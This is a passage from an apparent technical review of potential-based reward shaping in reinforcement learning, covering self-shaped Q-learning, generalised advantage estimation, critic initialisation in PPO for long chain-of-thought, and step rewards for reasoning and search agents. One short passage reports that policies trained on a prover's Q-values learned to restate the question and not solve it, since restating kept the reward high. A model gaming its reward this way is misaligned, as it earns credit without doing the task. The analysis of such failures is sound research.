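(1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γ( (1 − κ)V_tgt(s') + κV_on(s') ) − Q_on(s,a) − κ( V_on(s) − Q_on(s,a) ) ]

This is advantage learning with smaller rewards, except that the value of the next state is now a mixture of the online and target networks' estimates. The online network contributes two thirds of the mixture at η = 2 and ten elevenths at η = 10, which leaves the target network with little influence.

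More recent values can be useful. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) measured how DQN's online network moved between refreshes of the target network in four small Atari-like games. In 97.8 percent of the snapshots, the online network's parameters were closer to the next target network's than the current target network's were. On average, the distance was about a third smaller. An agent that relies entirely on the target network is therefore often learning from values it is about to replace.

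Pleiss and colleagues selected training data instead of changing the targets. Their method draws more stored moves than it needs and keeps those on which the two networks' targets agree best. It raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38 percent. They warn that using the online network to supply the targets themselves creates immediate feedback, so their result is stronger evidence for using recent information than for the mixture in self-shaping.

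Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether fresher values help. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) reports that adding a target network made Q-learning worse on its test tasks. In *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network*, Asadi, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) kept the online network close to the target network and improved both DQN and Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on Atari. If fresher values explain the gain from self-shaping, refreshing the target network more often should also help an unshaped agent. Adamczyk and colleagues did not test this, since they used one refresh interval throughout.

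### When the feedback runs away

A neural network cannot change the value of one state without affecting others. Suppose an update raises V_on(s) by a small amount δ and also raises V_on(s') by ρδ. The shaping reward then changes the target for s by

η(γρ − 1)δ

If ρ is 0.9, η is 2 and γ is 0.99, the target falls by 0.22δ, which slows the estimate's rise. In DQN without shaping or a target network, the target would rise by 0.89δ, so the estimate would be updated toward a target that rises with it.

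The feedback becomes dangerous when the target rises by more than the estimate did. This happens when ρ exceeds (1 + 1/η)/γ:

| Agent, with γ = 0.99 | Runaway when ρ is above |
|---|---|
| Self-shaping, η = 1 | 2.02 |
| Self-shaping, η = 2 | 1.52 |
| Self-shaping, η = 10 | 1.11 |
| No shaping and no target network | 1.01 |

An unshaped agent with a target network has no such limit between refreshes, because the target does not move. At η = 10, self-shaping is nearly as vulnerable to instability as DQN without a target network. An update for one state would rarely raise the next state's value by 50 percent more than it raises that state's own value, but 11 percent more is more plausible, for example if the network responds more strongly to features of the next state.

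This plausibly explains why a moderate η works best. It speeds up learning while the target network still has some influence, whereas a larger η adds noise and leaves less protection against feedback. The explanation relies on simple calculations with one or two states, and no one seems to have measured ρ or the correlation of errors in a self-shaped network.

### Comparisons that are still missing

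Since self-shaping changes several things at once, each possible cause needs its own unshaped comparison. For η = 2, the rearranged TD error suggests these:

| Possible cause of the gain | Change to ordinary DQN that would test it |
|---|---|
| Larger steps relative to the values | Divide the rewards by 3, or triple the learning rate |
| Extra push on non-greedy actions | Advantage learning with κ = 2/3 |
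| Fresher values for the next state | Take two thirds of the next state's value from the online network |

With Adam, making all three changes and dividing the rewards by 3 should give almost the same agent as self-shaping, apart from the limit on gradient length. Testing the changes separately would show which ones matter. We can't tell from the earlier Atari results for advantage learning, because those agents trained for longer and used different settings.

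Bahrpeyma proposes, as a standard for future studies, that moving potentials also be compared with the best available static potential, to show whether the potential needs to change at all, and with the same potential frozen, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of its movement. An Atari agent could use the values its network had after a million steps as a fixed potential for a new run. He also asks for comparable tuning of every method, since in the Atari study self-shaping had six candidate settings in each game and the baseline had one.

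No independent replication of the Atari results is known, nor any later experiment by the same group testing the method further. In their public code, *ShapedRL*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues still list their ideas for varying η and better convergence bounds as future work. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review also describes the stability of self-shaping with neural networks and replayed data as an open problem.

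## The critic as potential in policy-gradient methods

If the potential Φ is the agent's own value estimate V, the shaped reward r + γV(s') − V(s) is the TD error. Actor-critic methods compute this error at every step to improve their policy, so they already use the value estimate as a potential.

### Policy gradients, baselines and critics

A policy-gradient method does not derive its policy from Q-values. It trains a separate network, the actor, which gives each action a probability π(a|s). After collecting a batch of runs, it changes the actor's parameters in the direction

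Σₜ Ψₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and the score Ψₜ sets the size and sign of the change. The simplest score is the return from step t onwards. It is correct on average but noisy, because it depends on every random event in the rest of the run.

Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the score reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose two equally likely actions in a state earn 10 and 11. With the returns as scores, either action becomes more probable whenever the agent samples it, and the better one gains on average only because its updates are slightly larger. With a baseline of 10.5, the scores are −0.5 and +0.5, so every sample shifts probability toward the better action. The average gradient is the same in both cases because the probabilities always add up to 1, so a score shared by all the actions cannot raise them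 all.

The usual baseline is a critic, a network that estimates the value V(s) of the current policy. The return minus V(s) estimates the advantage of the chosen action over that policy's average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that the exact advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. PPO normally estimates the advantage with their method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE).

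### Generalised advantage estimation as reward shaping

Let δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) be the shaped reward at step t with the critic as the potential. Adding up these rewards with the usual discount makes the critic's intermediate values cancel:

δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + … = (return from step t) − V(sₜ)

Shaping alone therefore gives the agent only a baseline. GAE adds a second discount, λ, between 0 and 1:

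Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Schulman and colleagues justify the steeper discount with a response function, which measures how much an action changes the average reward a given number of steps later. In the original task, an action may affect rewards far in the future. If V is exactly the current policy's value, an action affects only the shaped reward it earns immediately, because every later shaped reward averages zero whatever the agent does now. The later terms then add only noise, which a smaller λ suppresses. With an approximate critic, they also contain part of the action's effect, and a smaller λ suppresses that too.

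At λ = 1, the estimate is the return minus V(sₜ), and the average gradient is correct for any critic. At λ = 0, the estimate is the TD error alone, which has low variance but gives a biased gradient unless the critic is accurate.

GAE is also closely related to HuRL, which combines a discount factor of λγ with a guess at V*. Rearranging the GAE sum gives

Âₜ = Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ[ rₜ₊ₖ + (1 − λ)γV(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁) ] − V(sₜ), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

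The sum is the return in HuRL's modified task, with the critic in place of the guess.

### A three-step run with a wrong critic

In state 1, an agent chooses between two equally likely actions. Exiting ends the run with a reward of 0.5. Continuing leads through states 2 and 3, where the agent has no choice, and earns 0, 0 and finally 1. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 0.81, which is 0.31 more than exiting. The critic undervalues all three states:

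| State | True value | Critic | Shaped reward for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

Exiting has an estimated advantage of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for every λ, because no further rewards follow. The estimate for continuing depends on λ:

| λ | Continue | Exit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
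| 0 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.10 | 0.31 |

At λ = 1, the critic's errors in states 2 and 3 cancel. Its error in state 1 makes both estimates 0.055 too high, which doesn't affect their difference. At λ = 0, the agent learns to exit, because the critic's low value for state 2 outweighs a reward the agent has received. Collecting more runs doesn't help unless the critic improves. In this example, any λ above about 0.4 favours the right action.

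A higher λ makes the estimate noisier. If the final reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the estimate for continuing falls 0.81 above or below its average at λ = 1, 0.20 above or below at λ = 0.5, and does not vary at λ = 0.

Schulman and colleagues got their best results with λ between 0 and 1. They found the bias at λ = 0 "prohibitively large". On cart-pole, the best λ was between 0.92 and 0.99 over 21 random seeds. For a simulated walking biped, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 over nine runs. When the biped had to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well.

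### How this differs from self-shaped Q-learning

The potential in GAE estimates the value of the current policy, whereas the self-shaping potential settles at a fraction of V*. GAE's critic learns from the original rewards, so the shaped rewards do not feed back into it. In this respect, the critic resembles a second value function trained in parallel.

Schulman and colleagues compute all the advantages in a batch with the old critic, update the policy, and only then update the critic, so the potential is static within each batch. If they updated the critic first, it could fit the new data so closely that every TD error became zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Each batch also contains only fresh runs, so no stored reward was shaped with an outdated potential.

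These conditions are enough for the potential to change between batches without biasing the gradient when λ = 1, but not when λ < 1. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) requires shaping to use the same discount as the return, in addition to a zero terminal potential. When λ < 1, GAE shapes with γ but sums the shaped rewards with discount γλ, which lowers variance but loses the guarantee.

Adding another potential to an actor-critic method may have little effect. If the critic learns the shaped task perfectly, it outputs V(s) − Φ(s), and the new TD error is

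r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[ V(s') − Φ(s') ] − [ V(s) − Φ(s) ] = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The added potential disappears at every λ. It can help only while the critic is inaccurate, or if the potential contains information the critic cannot obtain.

### A badly initialised critic

When policy-gradient methods train a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action and the text so far is the state. The reward usually comes only at the end, and γ is usually 1. Practitioners commonly set λ to 0.95 and initialise the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that this combination failed on mathematics problems that require a long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. As training began, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote much shorter responses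 and solved fewer problems.

A reward model is trained to score only finished responses, so it tends to give lower scores to text that is further from complete. When the score is used as a potential, it rises as the text gets longer, and tokens get a positive shaped reward just for extending it. If the score rises by 0.001 per token, the excess reward adds up to 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02 for a token far from the end. Yuan and colleagues found the largest excess on early tokens and attribute the shorter responses to it.

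This explanation is incomplete, because an excess shared by every possible next token acts as a baseline and cancels on average. The error can shorten responses only if it also differs between continuing and stopping, and a plot of advantages against token position can't show that difference. The remedy is better evidence that the critic caused the collapse. Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on responses from the frozen initial policy before reinforcement learning began, and response length no longer collapsed.

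They found a second problem in how the final reward reaches early tokens. At λ = 0.95, its direct weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The critic has to carry the rest of the signal, but it normally learns from targets with the same λ. They therefore trained the critic with λ = 1 and kept a lower λ for the policy. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

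| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO, critic initialised from a reward model | 5.6 |
| Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for critic, 0.9 for policy | 34.3 |
| Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for critic, 0.95 for policy | 41.3 |
| Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for critic, 0.99 for policy | 41.9 |
| Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for both | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Yuan and colleagues report an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 in their introduction, but the length limit also changed from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens between those two results.

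They report a separate test in which the two λ values were equal, which also scored 29.4. Two of its other three results match those of the run with both λ values set to 1, so the two may be the same run. If so, the experiments do not show what a pretrained critic achieves when both are 0.95.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, even when λ is below 1. This is true of the subtracted term V(sₜ), but the estimate also contains the critic's values for later states, which can add bias. In the three-step example, those values reversed the choice at λ = 0.

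### Rewarding progress under another policy

A designer can also reward each step of a chain of thought for its progress, meaning how much it raises the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, show that the policy's own chance of success is useless for this purpose. Progress measured this way is the advantage under the current policy π, so with a weight of α the score for a step becomes

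Q^π(s,a) + αA^π(s,a)

Subtracting the baseline V^π(s) from this leaves (1 + α)A^π(s,a), so the average policy gradient is 1 + α times the gradient from the final outcome alone. Self-shaping has a similar effect in TD(0), where it multiplies the learning rate by 1 + η.

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a different policy, which they call the prover. It must succeed more often after some of the steps that the trained policy takes than after others. One option is best-of-K, which samples K responses from the policy and keeps the best. If one response succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2:

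| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A prover gives almost no signal if it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's improvement. The bound grows with how strongly the prover distinguishes the policy's actions, and falls if the prover ranks them very differently from the policy.

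For the experiments, they trained networks to predict the prover's advantages and used these predictions to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Accuracy was more than 7 percent higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training matched the accuracy of outcome rewards with about a sixth of the samples. The smaller model was the better prover for both policies, and the provers stayed fixed while the policies improved.

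Progress under a prover μ looks like potential-based shaping with Φ = V^μ and γ = 1. If training credited each step with all later progress, as it does with ordinary rewards, the sum would telescope to the final outcome minus V^μ(s), and the average gradient would again be a multiple of the outcome gradient for any prover. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, which is like using λ = 0 for the shaping reward and λ = 1 for the outcome. The prover can then change what the policy learns, but the 1999 guarantee no longer applies.

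Policies trained with a strong prover's Q-values as step rewards, instead of its advantages, learned only to rephrase the question and did not solve it. Restating the question left the prover's chance of success high, so that step earned a high reward.

### Rewarding each turn by the model's own confidence

Search agents are language models that alternate between reasoning and search queries before giving an answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), reward each turn before the last by the increase in the model's probability of the correct answer, computed as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The final turn earns an F1 score for word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

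*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses the log probability of any accepted answer as the potential, computed by a copy of the policy that stays frozen or changes only at intervals. It sets the terminal potential to zero, so the reward for the last turn also includes minus the potential reached before it.

In both methods the model supplies the probability, but the training program has to supply the correct answer. The potential therefore contains information that the agent lacks, unlike the potential in self-shaping. Any gain may come from that information, so it does not show that an agent can benefit from its own value estimate alone.

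The telescoping sum provides a test for whether such rewards keep the potential form. With a zero final potential, only the starting potential is left, as *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves for runs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, so the total shaping reward must not depend on what the agent does. Consider two runs with two searches each, where both final answers are correct. Useful searches raise the model's probability for the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.8, while useless ones leave it at 0.1. With a weight of 1 in TIPS, the rewards in addition to the score for the answer are:

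| Method | Useful searches | Total | Useless searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO | 0.2, 0.5, 0 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| TIPS | 1.10, 0.98, 0.22 | 2.30 | 0, 0, 2.30 | 2.30 |

The shaping rewards in TIPS always sum to minus the starting potential, so they don't change which policy is best. IGPO never subtracts the final potential, so its shaping rewards sum to the final probability minus the initial one. This changes the objective by also rewarding the agent's confidence before it answers.

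IGPO then normalises the rewards, which changes the objective further. Wang and colleagues take each turn's reward, subtract the average over all turns in a group of runs, and divide by the standard deviation. They then credit each turn with all the rewards that follow. Suppose two runs answer correctly and both gain 0.2 in confidence, one from a single search and the other from three searches with gains of 0.1, 0.1 and 0. With a reward of 1 for the answer turn, each run earns 1.2 in total, and the average over the six turns is 0.4. After subtraction, the totals are 0.4 and −0.4, so training favours the shorter run. That preference may be useful, but it comes from the normalisation, not the task. Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation among the parts of modern training systems that can affect optimality guarantees.

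Wang and colleagues tested IGPO on seven question-answering datasets with Google search. The table gives average F1 scores for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, in billions of parameters:

| Rewards | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, as in GRPO | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Confidence gains only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

Part of the improvement comes from prompts where all the sampled runs earn the same reward, for example because they all fail. GRPO alone learns nothing from these prompts, but the confidence gains usually still differ between the runs and so provide a training signal. Such prompts are more common with weaker models, which fits the larger improvement in the 3B model.

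Because TIPS keeps the potential form, its effect is more limited in theory. Xie and colleagues trained with PPO and set both γ and λ to 1. By their derivation, the shaping rewards from turn k onwards add up to a number that depends only on the text before that turn. A useful search earns a positive reward, but the shaping rewards from later turns cancel it in the return that the policy learns from. The potential therefore acts as an additional baseline. It can still reduce noise because it depends on the correct answer, which the critic has no access to.

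This may be enough to matter in practice. Across seven datasets, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 37.3 percent with PPO to 41.7 percent for the 7B model, and from 30.2 to 33.6 percent for the 3B model. Xie and colleagues report the 7B gain as 11.8 percent, which is relative to the PPO score. The gains were largest on questions that require several facts. For the 7B model, the score rose from 32.9 to 43.0 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 63.7 to 64.3 percent on TriviaQA. These scores are not comparable with those of IGPO because it used a different measure and search tool.

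Refreshing the copy of the policy changes the potential. Xie and colleagues argue that this only changes a baseline, though they observed small shifts in the returns until the critic adapted. *Length Value Model* (2026) gives the usual warning about potentials that change during training, but the average gradient remains correct if λ = 1, the runs are fresh, and each run uses the same copy throughout.

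Later methods differ in which model supplies the probability and which tokens receive the credit. *A²TGPO* (2026) keeps IGPO's signal from the current policy. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen reference model so that the reward does not drift as the policy changes. It also does not pass a turn's reward back to earlier turns. *IG-Search* (2026) assigns the information gain to the tokens of the search query that produced it. With a 3B model, it answered 43.0 percent of questions exactly, 1.6 points more than the best method that rewarded only whole runs. Each training step took about 6.4 percent longer. Neither CIGPO nor IG-Search cancels a turn's reward later, so both can change the policy's preferences directly, as Setlur and colleagues' method does.

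Other recent work uses the potential form only as a guide. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of the agent's runs and converts the differences between these potentials into an advantage signal. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a potential based on the value of a partial proof, but claims no guarantee from it because the true value is unknown.
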